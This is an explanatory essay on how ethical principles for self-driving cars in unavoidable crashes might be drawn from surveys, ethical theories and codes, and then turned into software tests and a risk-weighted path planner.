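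The objection to moral colonialism also supports relativism less than it seems to. The claim that no country should impose its values on another is itself universal. If most people in a car-exporting country believed they should spread their values, simple relativism would imply that they were right to try. Pölzler accepts that neither relativism nor universalism entails tolerance. He relies mainly on the prediction that countries would resent foreign programs and delay buying the cars, a concern that universalists can also take seriously.

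Finding out what a society believes is also difficult. Pölzler asks whether a "society" means a whole cultural region, a country, or somewhere as small as Bavaria, in which case a car might need thousands of settings. He also asks whether a simple majority is enough, and whether a "belief" is a first reaction or a considered opinion. This last problem is serious because, in the surveys on age, the majority's answer changed when people could choose equal treatment. A relativist has to decide which answer is the society's belief before the car can follow it.

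Governments could exploit this difficulty. Udo Di Fabio, who led the German ethics commission, worried that China might program cars to spare people with high scores in its social-credit system, which rewards and penalises citizens for their conduct. Governments can tamper with any software, but Pölzler thinks a relativistic car would make tampering easier. Its program would change often to follow public opinion, so people would find it harder to notice an illegitimate change, and officials could reword a survey until it produced the result they wanted.

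Pölzler does not endorse the relativistic car. He thinks we are uncertain whether morality is universal or relative. This uncertainty also weakens his point about moral uncertainty, because a relativist can be sure that a car should follow the majority only if relativism is true.

### Why agreement is not proof

If universalism is true, agreement between cultures is evidence for a moral claim only when people's judgements are reliable and partly independent. A result named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet makes this precise. Suppose three people judge a question independently, and each has a probability *p* of being right. The majority is right with probability

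*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

If three people answer independently and each has a probability *p* = 0.6 of being right, the majority is right with probability about 0.65, so it is more reliable than any one person. At *p* = 0.4 the figure is about 0.35, so the majority is less reliable. Adding more people strengthens both effects. With forty million decisions, the majority could therefore be almost certainly right or almost certainly wrong, and the number of decisions does not show which. If people copy one another or share the same bias, their answers are not independent, and adding more people has little effect.

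People in every group of countries judge a killing worse if the killer uses personal force, meaning muscle power. It is hard to see why this should matter in itself, since a victim dropped through a trapdoor dies too. Humans may simply share an aversion to shoving people to their deaths, which would make them agree about such cases whether or not the distinction was morally important. Users in nearly all countries also spared women more often than men, yet when Americans and Britons could choose equal treatment, hardly anyone wanted cars to favour women.

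Disagreement doesn't disprove a moral principle either. People in different places once disagreed about the cause of cholera, even though bacteria caused it everywhere. Some moral disagreements come from different beliefs about facts. For example, two people may disagree about jaywalkers because one lives in a city with few crossings. People also favour their own side, as the British and Japanese participants did when they imagined a relative in the car.

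A relativist can reply that some disagreement would remain even if everyone had the facts and was impartial. That may be true, and it would be a reason for each side to be less confident. But it would not show that both sides are right, because nihilists, who believe there are no moral truths, can explain the same disagreement by saying that neither side is right.

Agreement still matters because a government that puts self-driving cars on public roads exposes people to risks they did not individually choose, and it is more justified in doing so if those people had a say in the rules and can accept them. Universalists therefore have a reason to allow regional settings on questions where informed people disagree, such as whether a car may hit one pedestrian to save four passengers. Britain and Japan could then pass different laws on that question, but no majority in either country could authorise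 a car to select victims by race.

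## How are shared principles drawn from surveys, theories and codes?

A government that wants crash rules its citizens can accept has to find out what those rules are. Researchers have tried to do this by picking rules out of several sources, counting majorities, training statistical models, interviewing experts and testing public opinion against ethical theories. Their results differ, even when they use the same data.

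### Picking rules by hand

Tang and colleagues read surveys, theories and codes and pick out the rules that seem to have support. The table shows what they cite for each of their four principles.

| Principle | Support cited |
|---|---|
| Treat people equally | the fairness foundation; the German code; evidence that detectors miss more children than adults |
| Put people before animals | the Moral Machine; the German code |
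| Minimise casualties | the safety goals of self-driving technology; the Moral Machine; planning software that already reduces risk |
| Protect people who obey the traffic rules | one result from Liu and colleagues' survey |

These are very different kinds of support. The detection gap shows that cars may fail to treat people equally, but it doesn't show that people think cars should. The planning software shows what some engineers have built. Only the principle about animals has clear support from both a large survey and an official code.

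Choosing principles by hand can combine laws, theories and surveys, which is hard to do with a formula. But Tang and colleagues do not explain how many sources must support a principle, or which source prevails when two conflict. Someone else could read the same sources and add a fifth principle, that a car should protect people outside it before its passengers, because the German code forbids sacrificing people who did not help create the risk and Moral Machine users slightly favoured pedestrians.

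### Counting majorities

In *A Study of Common Principles for Decision-Making in Moral Dilemmas*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022; not the team that tested pedestrian detectors) looked for rules in a single set of surveys. They reanalysed public data on 1,693 participants from five American studies by Bonnefon and colleagues about cars that sacrifice their passengers.

They first calculated how closely people's choices tracked their gender, their age and their feelings about self-driving cars. The strongest factor was not the same in every study, and from this they concluded that personal factors have little influence. That does not follow, because a factor can matter a great deal in one situation and hardly at all in another. They then looked at what most participants preferred in each scenario and arrived at three rules:

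1. When one person faces one, protect the passenger, or a law-abiding pedestrian at the roadside, rather than a pedestrian who has burst into the road.
2. When one person faces two such pedestrians, follow the moral preference of the law-abiding person. If the one person is a child, protect the child.
3. When one person faces three or more, protect the larger group.

This list ranks its principles, unlike Tang and colleagues' list. Suppose three people run into the road and the car can avoid them only by hitting a man at the roadside. Under the third rule, the car would hit the man, whereas Tang and colleagues' principle about traffic rules would make it more likely to hit the three people.

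The data support some rules better than others. In the first study, 77 percent of participants had the car stay on course and kill a single pedestrian instead of its passenger. Li and colleagues interpret this as support for protecting people who obey the law. But the scenario described only a pedestrian suddenly appearing, not whether the pedestrian had broken the law, and participants imagined being the passenger, so they may have wanted to save themselves. No scenario had three or four pedestrians, so the threshold in the third rule is a guess about where opinion changes between two and five pedestrians.

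The rule about children has the least support. The study that put a child in the car had 10 or 20 pedestrians, never two. The child was also the participant's own, so the low approval for sacrificing the car's occupants may reflect parents' love for their children rather than a belief that cars should put children first.

Li and colleagues present their principles as generally acceptable to society. Yet the same surveys found little support for a law forcing cars to swerve.

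### Learning weights from choices

A statistical model can estimate how people trade one consideration against another, without a researcher choosing the rules. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, built one from Moral Machine data. They describe each outcome by the features of the people it saves, and assume that a respondent gives every feature a weight *w*. The value *u* of an outcome is the sum of these weights, and the probability that the respondent chooses to swerve is

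P(swerve) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*u*(swerve) − *u*(stay)))

In an invented example, a respondent gives a weight of 1 to each human, an extra 0.5 to a child and an extra 0.8 to someone crossing legally. Swerving would save a child crossing on green, worth 2.3, and kill two adults crossing on red, worth 2. The difference of 0.3 gives a probability of about 57 percent that the respondent swerves. With three adults instead of two, the difference is −0.7 and the probability drops to 33 percent. The weights show where one consideration starts to outweigh another, which a list of principles does not. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) make the same case in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*. They argue that ordinary experiments often identify principles but do not predict which will prevail when they conflict, and that the Moral Machine data are large enough to build a model that does.

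Thirteen answers are too few to estimate one person's weights reliably. Kim and colleagues therefore assume that the weights of people in a group, such as a country, follow a normal distribution around a group average, which they call the group norm. The model can also estimate correlations between weights. If people who strongly protect babies usually protect pregnant women too, a person's answer about babies is also evidence of how much weight they give to pregnant women.

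In a test, the model predicted five of each respondent's answers from the other eight. Its accuracy improved as the group grew from four people to 128. A version that treated each respondent in isolation did not improve, so other people's choices helped predict an individual's. A separate sample of 1,727 Americans took longer over dilemmas for which the model's prediction was close to 50 percent.

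Kim and colleagues call the weights "moral principles", which stretches the term. *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning* (Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger, 2020) lists being an executive, homeless, a criminal or physically fit among the 18 features. By this usage, a slight tendency to save executives counts as a moral principle, just as a strong tendency to save humans does.

A group average can also hide disagreement. If half of a country's people give youth a weight of +2 and the other half give it −2, the average is 0, the same as if nobody cared about age. A normal distribution has a single peak, so it describes such a country badly. Wiedeman and colleagues simulated populations whose weights had skewed distributions, and found that a neural network predicted their choices better than Kim and colleagues' type of model. But they did not test the network on real respondents, and it predicts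 choices without estimating any weights, so researchers cannot draw principles from it.

### Letting the models vote

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, propose doing without principles. Ethicists have failed to agree on them for centuries, so the car should hold a simulated election instead. The method has four steps:

1. Voters compare pairs of crash outcomes. The researchers used 18,254,285 comparisons by 1,303,778 Moral Machine users, about 14 each.
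2. A computer learns a model of each voter's preferences, which also covers crashes the voter never saw.
3. It combines these models into one that approximates the preferences of all the voters.
4. In a real crash, the car uses the combined model to work out how people would rank the available paths, and applies a voting rule.

The last step applies only if the car cannot avoid the dilemma and the law does not settle it. In Germany, the law would already rule out many of the voters' preferences, including those about age.

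In the version they built, each outcome *a* has an average value *μ*(*a*), and people's opinions vary around it. The share of voters who prefer *a* to *b* is

P(*a* over *b*) = Φ(*μ*(*a*) − *μ*(*b*))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A gap of 0.5 gives *a* about 69 percent of the vote.

Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, under this model, the choice of voting rule does not affect who dies, even though voting rules can disagree about the winner in general. The outcome with the highest average value wins, or at least ties, under any rule that treats all voters alike, treats all outcomes alike, and never penalises an outcome for gaining support. This is because every ranking that puts that outcome above a rival is at least as common as the same ranking with the two swapped. The proof depends on the model's assumptions about how opinions vary. A follow-up, *Classes of Aggregation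 Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022), considers two definitions of the "best" alternative and what a good voting rule should do under each.

A more serious problem is that the method ignores the size of the majority. If the gap is only 0.025, voters split about 51 to 49, but every car chooses the majority's outcome in every such crash. The method also gives no reasons. A woman who asks why a car hit her husband would learn only that his death ranked as less bad than the alternative in a model of other people's preferences.

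### Asking experts for their reasons

Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025), in *All things equal*, interviewed 46 people who develop, study or regulate self-driving cars to find out why they hold their opinions. In one of the two scenarios, a car comes round a blind bend and must hit one of two pedestrians. In the other, a boulder falls in front of the car, and the car must either hit it and kill the occupant or swerve onto the pavement and kill a pedestrian. After each answer, the interviewer changed the details, for example by adding people or making someone younger, and asked whether the expert still agreed with their first answer.

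Thirteen experts kept their opinion in both scenarios, eight changed it in both, and eight changed it in one. Eleven wavered without settling on a new view, and six avoided the question. The researchers sorted the experts' reasons into themes, including the number of lives (mentioned by 17 experts), the rules of the road (10), responsibility or risk (10), the moral character of the people involved (5), and protecting the car's occupants (3).

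Interviews can show that people reach the same answer for different reasons. One expert would steer towards a single person rather than a group because a group's movements are harder to predict. That reason would no longer apply if software became better at predicting crowds, but someone who believes more deaths are worse would still have a reason to make the same choice. Another expert refused to trade lives at all, comparing it to killing a healthy person for their organs.

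The interviews provide little evidence of a consensus. Only 37 percent of the experts mentioned the most common theme, and Milford and colleagues report "very little observable homogeneity" in the experts' opinions. The interviewers improvised their follow-up questions, so the counts do not show how much weight each reason carries. Most of the experts were from Western countries, and more than half were recruited for a Swiss group.

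### Passing public opinion through ethical theories

Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, adapt reflective equilibrium, the method that Bergmann and colleagues applied to age. CREP takes its judgements about cases from the public and produces a policy, without requiring anyone to settle which ethical theory is correct.

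Researchers first screen the survey data by discarding answers that depend on wording or passing moods, checking that the sample represents the population and, where possible, comparing what people say with what they do. They then compare the remaining preferences with the main ethical theories and existing guidelines. A preference gains support from every theory it fits. If most reasonable theories reject it, policymakers should ignore it, however popular it is. Citizens' juries can discuss the results before policymakers and experts draft a policy, which then goes through the normal democratic process.

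Savulescu and colleagues apply this approach to the Moral Machine. They reject the preference for saving women because utilitarian, Kantian and contractualist ethics all reject it. They accept the preference for saving more people because utilitarianism and contractualism support it, even though a strict Kantian might toss a coin. They cite an earlier study in which 107 of 109 participants chose to save five lives rather than toss a coin to decide between saving one and saving five.

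Participants in the same study saved the person with more years to live when the difference was large, but often preferred a coin toss when it was small. Under a proposed compromise based on these findings, a car might save a 10-year-old rather than an 80-year-old, but choose at random between a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old.

Savulescu and colleagues seem to screen the age data too leniently. They think framing effects are unlikely because Moral Machine users gave similar answers whether they relied on pictures or text. Bigman and Gray used a harder test, which let people choose to treat young and old equally, and support for sparing the young fell sharply.

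Counting how many theories support a principle also has a weakness, because the theories may overlap. The contractualism in this analysis is a version of John Rawls's, in which people choose rules without knowing who they will be. Savulescu and colleagues note that these choices often match utilitarian ones, so support from both theories may be little more than the same argument counted twice. They also say they have no formula for handling a popular preference that some theories support and others reject, such as a preference based on age.

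### Why the lists disagree about children

The table compares the results on three questions.

| Source | Number of lives | Age | Traffic rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | save more | ignore age | protect those who obey |
| Li and colleagues | save three or more before one | save one child before two adults | protect the law-abiding when one faces one |
| Kim and colleagues | a learned weight | learned weights | learned weights |
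| Noothigattu and colleagues | a vote in each crash | a vote in each crash | a vote in each crash |
| Milford and colleagues | a reason for 17 of 46 experts | not a main theme | a reason for 10 of 46 experts |
| Savulescu and colleagues | save more | perhaps save the much younger | left open |

The sharpest conflict is between the two lists of principles, which treat age differently. Li and colleagues give children priority, although their data include no crash that forces a choice between one child and two adults. Tang and colleagues leave age out, even though their largest dataset shows a strong preference for sparing the young. They cite the Moral Machine for two of its three strongest preferences but do not explain why they omit the third, which is for sparing the young.

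Tang and colleagues seem to count a survey preference only if the German code does not forbid it, though they never say so. Rule 9 excludes preferences based on age, gender, fitness and status. The preferences for humans, larger groups and lawful pedestrians remain because the code does not forbid any of them outright. The code also adds the principle of equal treatment, for which Tang and colleagues cite no survey support.

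This filter has a good justification, that a majority's preferences should not override people's rights. But that is a moral premise, and anyone who rejects it can use the same sources to argue for putting children first. The filter also lets fourteen members of a German commission veto the preferences of millions of respondents from other countries.

Savulescu and colleagues use a more permissive filter, which they state openly. They reject a preference if most reasonable theories reject it, so a prohibition in one code is not enough to exclude it. This is why the preference for sparing the young partly survives in their analysis. A third option would be to keep only the preferences that people still express when they can ask for equal treatment. This would exclude preferences based on gender and leave those based on age in doubt, but it would also weaken Tang and colleagues' principle about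 traffic rules, which only a slim majority of Americans supported when given that option.

### What makes a principle shared?

Philosophers have several accounts of how people can share principles while disagreeing about theory. A large majority in a survey is not enough to establish a shared principle under any of these accounts.

The philosopher W. D. Ross argued in *The Right and the Good* (1930) that people have several basic "prima facie" duties, such as keeping promises, helping others and not harming them. A person should follow each one unless a stronger duty conflicts with it, and no formula ranks them in advance. The meta-principles work in much the same way if each is read with an all-else-equal clause.

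For Ross, a principle is shared if thoughtful people recognise it as true after reflection. He compared their moral convictions to the observations a science depends on. But his list supports the meta-principles less than one might expect, because he understood justice as happiness in proportion to merit. This is closer to the view of the five experts who would consider people's character than to the rule that a car must ignore it.

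The American ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, whose *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* first appeared in 1979, appeal to a common morality, the norms that everyone committed to morality accepts in any culture. They agreed on four principles for medicine, although Beauchamp leaned towards utilitarianism and Childress towards deontology. The rule against killing belongs to common morality, but a rule that puts children before pensioners probably does not, since many morally serious people reject it. It is hard to decide who counts as committed to morality, because a defender can save any norm by excluding the people who disagree with it.

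Rawls wanted political principles that citizens with different religions and philosophies could all support. In an overlapping consensus, each group accepts the same principles for its own moral reasons, not just as a truce. A rule that ignores gender is a good candidate. A Kantian can accept it because men and women have equal dignity, and a utilitarian can accept it because men's and women's lives contain about the same amount of happiness. Saving the greater number is a weaker candidate. Savulescu and colleagues accept it with support from two of three theories, but Rawls wanted agreement among all the reasonable views with a lasting following. He was also thinking of a country's basic institutions, so applying his idea to crash software extends it considerably.

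Parfit made the most ambitious claim in *On What Matters* (2011), where he argued that the best versions of Kantian ethics, contractualism and consequentialism lead to the same principles, like climbers on different sides of one mountain. A shared principle would be one that would make things go best if generally accepted, that everyone could rationally choose, and that nobody could reasonably reject. This test suits self-driving cars because a program is a general rule. Critics reply that Parfit reached agreement by revising the theories until they matched. The agreement excludes, for example, utilitarians who judge each act by its own results.

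### From preferences to duties

All the survey-based methods face an objection that goes back to the philosopher David Hume. Facts about what people prefer do not by themselves show what anyone ought to do. In *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) raise this objection against both the learned weights and the voting system. The lead author, Tae Wan Kim, is not the Richard Kim who developed the weights. Their example is the argument that dishonesty is ethical because few people are honest. It is invalid because it draws a conclusion about what is ethical from a premise that only describes how people behave.

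Using the learned weights only to summarise what people prefer avoids this error. But the abstract of the conference version of *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018) describes a model for "building moral autonomous vehicles". Designers who used it that way would need a premise such as "cars ought to reflect people's preferences". Kim, Donaldson and Hooker reject that premise because people often behave badly and some societies have accepted slavery. The Moral Machine's designers had already made an ethical choice by leaving race out of the dilemmas. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker think the result is neither an accurate record of a culture's values nor a sound moral standard.

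They propose a more limited use of surveys. Ethical principles set the conditions that an action must meet, and observation shows whether it meets them. One principle is that a person's reasons must still make sense if everyone with the same reasons acted the same way. Suppose the designer of a self-driving ambulance wants it to use its siren on every trip to save time. If all ambulances did this, other drivers might start to ignore sirens, and the sirens would no longer save time. A survey of drivers can help establish whether they would ignore them, but their opinion of the plan does not make it right or wrong.

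In another example, a pedestrian dashes in front of a car that has a second car close behind. Braking might cause a crash, but not braking is certain to kill or seriously injure the pedestrian. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker conclude that the driver must brake, because people must not act in ways that are certain to defeat others' legitimate plans. They see little point in asking other drivers about it. Their principle is less useful when every path is certain to kill someone, because it would then forbid them all.

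People who want to use survey data have three main replies. In each, they accept that preferences can't show what cars should do without a moral premise, and they offer a better premise than "cars should copy people".

One reply appeals to legitimacy. Savulescu and colleagues argue that in a democracy, matching public preferences counts in a policy's favour, though other reasons can outweigh it. This argument is more persuasive for rules that spread risk across everyone than for rules that let a majority shift risk onto a minority.

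Experiments can also help manufacturers and regulators understand what might undermine trust in driverless cars, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Sample Project*, a page about the Moral Machine. People may need that trust to adopt the cars. If safer cars save lives only when people use them, preferences matter because they can affect how many lives are saved. But buyers and the wider public can want different things. Milford and colleagues report that Mercedes-Benz was heavily criticised for a plan to put its cars' occupants first, although buyers tend to prefer such cars.

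The last reply is that moral intuitions are evidence. Savulescu and colleagues hold that a considered intuition gives some support to a moral claim unless bias explains the intuition, and more support if people in many cultures share it. They point out that ethical theories also depend on intuitions, those of a few philosophers who are also open to framing effects. Noothigattu and colleagues cite a related argument that combining many people's views may cancel out individual mistakes, though not shared biases.

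These replies can lead to different policies on the same preference. If most buyers insisted on cars that spare the young, public acceptance would be a reason to sell them. The same preference would count for little as evidence, because it weakens so much when people can ask for equal treatment. A parliament could debate the rule on grounds of legitimacy, but it would have to hear from the elderly people who would bear the extra risk and respect constitutional limits on majority power.

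## Can the principles be written as tests and rules for a driving system?

A parliament can state a principle in words, but engineers need it in a form that a computer can check or follow. They can write it as a test for a finished driving system, as Tang and colleagues propose, or build it into the software that plans the car's path.

### Testing without a known right answer

A driving system meets too many combinations of roads, weather and other road users for anyone to list the correct response to each, so testers often have no right answer to compare its output with.

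Metamorphic testing gets round this by checking whether a program's outputs on related inputs are consistent. Suppose a route planner gives 412 km as the shortest distance between two towns and 430 km for the way back, though every road is open in both directions. A tester who doesn't know the true distance can still tell that at least one answer is wrong. Testers call the required connection between the outputs a metamorphic relation.

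Liang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *AUTOMT*, give an example for cars. They add a red light to footage of a car approaching an intersection. The driving system should go slower in the edited version than in the original, whatever the ideal speed is in either. The researchers used language models to turn 38 German and 72 Californian traffic rules into relations of this kind. Their method found up to 20.55 percent more violations than the alternatives they tried.

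A system can pass such a test and still be wrong. A route planner that gives 500 km in both directions passes even if the distance is wrong, and so does a car that slows from 60 to 55 km/h and then runs the red light. A failure is more informative, but its seriousness depends on the rule behind the relation. Liang and colleagues take their rules from official rulebooks, while a moral relation has only as much authority as the principle it expresses.

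### Four principles as four formulas

Tang and colleagues treat a driving system as a function that takes a scenario *s* and returns a trace *π*(*s*), the record of how the car drove. They write one formula for each principle.

| Principle | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | if *r*(*s*₁) = *r*(*s*₂) and *p*(*s*₁) ≠ *p*(*s*₂), then *π*(*s*₁) = *π*(*s*₂) | If two scenarios differ only in protected attributes, such as age, gender, skin tone or height, the car must drive identically in both. |
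| People before animals | if *c*(*s*) = (human, pet), then Pr(hit human) < Pr(hit pet) | If a person and a pet are present, the car must be less likely to hit the person. |
| Fewer casualties | if *l*₁(*s*) < *l*₂(*s*), then Cas(*π*(*s*)) ≤ *l*₁(*s*) | If lane 1 has fewer people than lane 2, the car must cause no more casualties than there are people in lane 1. |
| Traffic rules | if *v*₁(*s*) is true and *v*₂(*s*) is false, then Pr₁(hit) > Pr₂(hit) | If the people in lane 1 have broken a traffic rule and those in lane 2 have not, the car must be more likely to hit those in lane 1. |

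The testing program starts with an existing scenario, changes one attribute, such as a pedestrian's gender, and runs both versions in a simulator. If a formula fails, the program records a moral issue.

Only the formula for equal treatment compares the car's behaviour in two scenarios. The other three each set a standard for a single scenario, so they are closer to ordinary tests with a known right answer. It therefore matters more that their standards are correct.

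### Problems with the formulas

The demand for identical traces is too strict. Sensor noise can make a car stop in slightly different places on two runs of the same scenario, and the formula would count a difference of one centimetre as immoral. A better version is

*d*(*π*(*s*₁), *π*(*s*₂)) ≤ *ε*

where *d* measures the gap between two traces and *ε* is a tolerance. Testers could set *ε* by running an unchanged scenario many times. If the stopping point normally varies by 20 cm, a gap of 10 cm between a run with a man and a run with a woman means nothing, but a consistent gap of two metres needs an explanation.

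Even with a tolerance, the formula penalises extra care. German law requires drivers to slow down near children, so a car that passes a child at 25 km/h and an adult at 35 km/h may be obeying the law but fails the test. Testers could avoid this by applying the formula only to the choice of path once a collision is unavoidable. The formula would also pass a car that never brakes or steers, because such a car treats everyone alike.

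The formulas about animals and traffic rules have a different fault. A car that stops in time for both a woman and her dog has zero probability of hitting either, so it fails the test because its probability of hitting the woman is not lower than its probability of hitting the dog. Tang and colleagues intend their tests for unavoidable collisions, but the formulas omit that condition. Testers would have to count only the runs in which the car hits exactly one of the two.

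With that correction, the formula about animals becomes too weak. A car that hits the person in 49 percent of these runs and the dog in 51 percent would pass, although few people would say it puts human life first. A tester could instead require that the car hit the person in fewer than, say, 1 percent of runs.

Claims about probability also need repeated runs. If a car hits the animal rather than the person in five runs out of five, that is fairly good evidence that it isn't choosing at random, because a car that did would get this result in only one of every 32 sets of five runs. But if the car's true probability of hitting the person is 40 percent, testers need about 150 runs for an 80 percent chance of showing that it is below one half. They also have to decide what to vary between runs, such as the starting speed or the sensor noise, because a simulator with no random variation gives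 the same result every time.

The casualty formula is better written, since a car that hits nobody passes it. But the principle behind it can conflict with equal treatment. If a frail man is in one lane and a healthy young woman is in the other, hitting the woman may cause fewer expected deaths because she is more likely to survive. A car that steered towards her for that reason would be choosing whom to hit by age and physical condition.

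### Two jaywalkers and one lawful pedestrian

Suppose two people are crossing on red in one lane and one person is crossing on green in the other. The car cannot stop, and anyone it hits will die. The casualty formula allows at most one death, so the car must never hit the pair. The traffic-rule formula requires the car to be more likely to hit the pair than the person crossing on green. No car can pass both tests. Even a car that chose at random would sometimes kill two people and fail the casualty test.

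Tang and colleagues apply the casualty formula only when all other attributes, such as age, gender and skin tone, are the same in both lanes, but they do not specify whether obeying the traffic rules is one of these attributes. If it is, only the traffic-rule formula applies to this case, because it has no such condition. The car must then be more likely to kill the two jaywalkers, even if there were ten of them.

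The result depends on how testers combine the two principles.

| How the principles are combined | Two jaywalkers or one lawful pedestrian | Ten jaywalkers or one lawful pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| No all-else-equal clause on either | every car fails | every car fails |
| A clause on the casualty principle only | hit the two | hit the ten |
| A clause on both | no verdict | no verdict |
| Casualties take priority | hit the one | hit the one |
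| Traffic rules take priority | hit the two | hit the ten |
| One lawful pedestrian counts as much as three jaywalkers | hit the two | hit the one |

Adding a clause to both principles removes the contradiction and limits the tests to cases where agreement is easiest to defend, but it lets a manufacturer do as it likes whenever the principles conflict. Ranking one principle strictly above the other settles every conflict. If casualties come first, traffic rules matter only when the numbers are equal, a modest role that many people could accept. If traffic rules come first, a car may kill any number of people because they crossed on red.

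An exchange rate, as in the last row, avoids both extremes, but somebody has to choose the number. Surveys are a poor guide to that choice because people are least consistent when the two sides nearly balance.

None of the four formulas includes the lane the car is already in, so they cannot express the rule that a car may not save the person in its path by shifting a serious danger onto someone else. Under that rule, the car would hit whoever was straight ahead, whether that was the two jaywalkers or the lawful pedestrian. Adding the car's original lane to the scenario would be technically simple, but it would change the principle.

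### A child, an adult and a boar

Tang and colleagues tried their method on the driving system built into VTD, a commercial driving simulator. They started the car at high speed, such as 100 km/h, so that it could not avoid a collision. In one scenario, a woman was on a zebra crossing in front of the car and a girl was on the crossing in the left lane. The car tended to avoid the woman and was more likely to hit the girl. In another, a person and a boar were on the crossing, and the car hit the person.

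Tang and colleagues treat these results as signs of moral faults. The second is a clear failure to protect a person before an animal, whatever caused it. But neither result shows that the system ranks children below adults or people below boars. The paper also does not report the number of runs.

The woman was straight ahead and the girl was to the left. A system that swerves left around any obstacle in its lane would hit the girl without distinguishing her from an adult. It might also react to the woman before checking whether the left lane was free. A car braking at 8 m/s² needs about 48 metres to stop from 100 km/h and 12 metres from 50 km/h. A system whose designers expected it to approach crossings slowly may have no sensible response at 100 km/h.

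The boar raises similar doubts. The system may not recognise boars at all, or it may avoid the heavier obstacle to protect its passengers. Engineers would need to know which, because they would fix the first fault with better detection and the second with a different rule.

### Swapping the positions

Testers could separate age from position by rerunning the scenario with the woman and the girl swapped. The table shows what two imaginary cars would do. One always swerves left around an obstacle, and the other always protects the adult.

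| Straight ahead | Left lane | Car that swerves left | Car that protects adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| woman | girl | hits the girl | hits the girl |
| girl | woman | hits the woman | hits the girl |

The two cars behave identically in the first row, which is the case that Tang and colleagues report. Only the second row distinguishes them.

Real systems may do a little of both, so each arrangement needs many runs with small random changes in speed and position. Let *a* be the share of runs in which the car hits the girl when she is in the left lane, and *b* the share when she is straight ahead. If the car always hits exactly one person, then

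age effect = *a* + *b* − 1

lane effect = *a* − *b*

The car that always swerves left has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, so its age effect is 0 and its lane effect is 1. The car that protects adults has *a* = 1 and *b* = 1, so its age effect is 1 and its lane effect is 0. If a real system had *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.3, its lane effect would be 0.6 and its age effect 0.2. Lane would influence its choices more than age, but it would still hit the girl in 60 percent of runs and the woman in 40 percent. With 100 runs of each arrangement, the random error in the age effect would be about 0.11 either way, so a result of 0.2 would be unlikely to be due to chance.

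The simulated woman and girl should also walk at the same speed. In a sample scenario from Tang and colleagues, the male and female pedestrians start in different positions and apparently walk at different speeds, so a test that only swapped the two could confuse the effect of gender with that of movement.

If an age effect remains, testers can look for its source by giving the planning software the pedestrians' true positions instead of the camera images. If the effect disappears, the fault is in detection, and a better detector might fix it. If the effect persists, the planner is responding to something about the girl, perhaps only her size. Tang and colleagues leave this search to later work.

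### Principles as weights on risk

Tests find faults only after engineers have built a system. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, by Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp of the Technical University of Munich, describes software that applies ethical principles while it chooses a path. It works in four steps:

1. The planner generates many possible paths from the car's current position and estimates the risk that each path poses to every road user.
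2. It sorts the paths by validity. Among other things, a valid path must stay below a maximum acceptable risk.
3. It calculates a cost for each path in the best available category.
4. The car follows the cheapest path for a moment, and the planner starts again.

The maximum acceptable risk applies in ordinary driving as well as in crashes. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed it, the car has to stay behind. The car weighs travel time and comfort along with risk when it has a valid path, but considers only risk when it has none.

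The risk to a person is *R* = *p* × *H*, where *p* is the probability of a collision and *H* is the expected harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. The planner derives *p* from predictions of where other road users will go. It calculates *H* from American crash data, using the speeds and masses of those involved and the angle and place of impact. Mass makes a large difference. If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 36 km/h hits a stationary pedestrian who weighs 75 kg, the pedestrian's speed in the model changes by about 34 km/h and the car's by less than 2 km/h.

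Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately leave age and gender out of *H*. This makes the estimate less accurate, since the same impact is more dangerous for an elderly person, but it stops the planner from steering towards people who are more likely to survive. The model also counts only injuries to people, so it gives no weight to an animal's injuries.

The cost of the risk on each path is

*J* = *w*_B·*J*_B + *w*_E·*J*_E + *w*_M·*J*_M − *w*_B·*J*_R

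The weights *w* determine how much each principle counts.

| Term | How the planner calculates it | Principle |
|---|---|---|
| *J*_B | the average of all road users' risks | keep total risk low |
| *J*_E | the average difference in risk between two road users | share risk equally |
| *J*_M | the largest harm *H* that anyone could suffer, raised to a power of at least 1 | protect whoever could be worst off, however unlikely the harm |
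| *J*_R | the average of *r* × *R*, where *r* is a person's responsibility for the danger, from 0 to just below 1 | give less weight to risks that people create themselves |

The published formula for *J*_R adds up these products without dividing by the number of road users. Taken literally, it could give a path a better score for putting someone in more danger if there are five road users and that person's responsibility is above 0.2. Geisslinger and colleagues meant to rule this out, so the table uses the average.

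The responsibility term reduces the dispute about jaywalkers to the choice of a number, *r*. Suppose an empty car must hit either two jaywalkers or one lawful pedestrian, and whoever it hits is certain to die. *J*_E and *J*_M are the same on both paths, because two of the three pairs of people face unequal risks either way and the worst harm is death. The remaining terms add up to an amount proportional to 2 × (1 − *r*) if the car hits the jaywalkers and to 1 if it hits the lawful pedestrian. The planner chooses the path with the lower total, so it hits the lawful pedestrian if *r* is below 0.5 and the jaywalkers if *r* is above 0.5. With ten jaywalkers, the threshold rises to 0.9. Geisslinger and colleagues do not propose a value of *r* for crossing on red, and leave this to further research and public deliberation.

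Valuing equality can also lead a planner to raise one person's risk without lowering anyone else's. Suppose a pedestrian's risk is 0.04 on either path, while the passenger's is 0.01 on the first and 0.04 on the second. The first path has an average risk of 0.025 and a difference in risk of 0.03. The second has an average of 0.04 and no difference. If the planner adds the average and the difference with equal weight, the first path totals 0.055 and the second 0.04, so it would choose the second and quadruple the passenger's risk. Philosophers call this levelling down, and many consider it a strong objection to valuing equality for its own sake. A small enough weight on equality would prevent it in this example.

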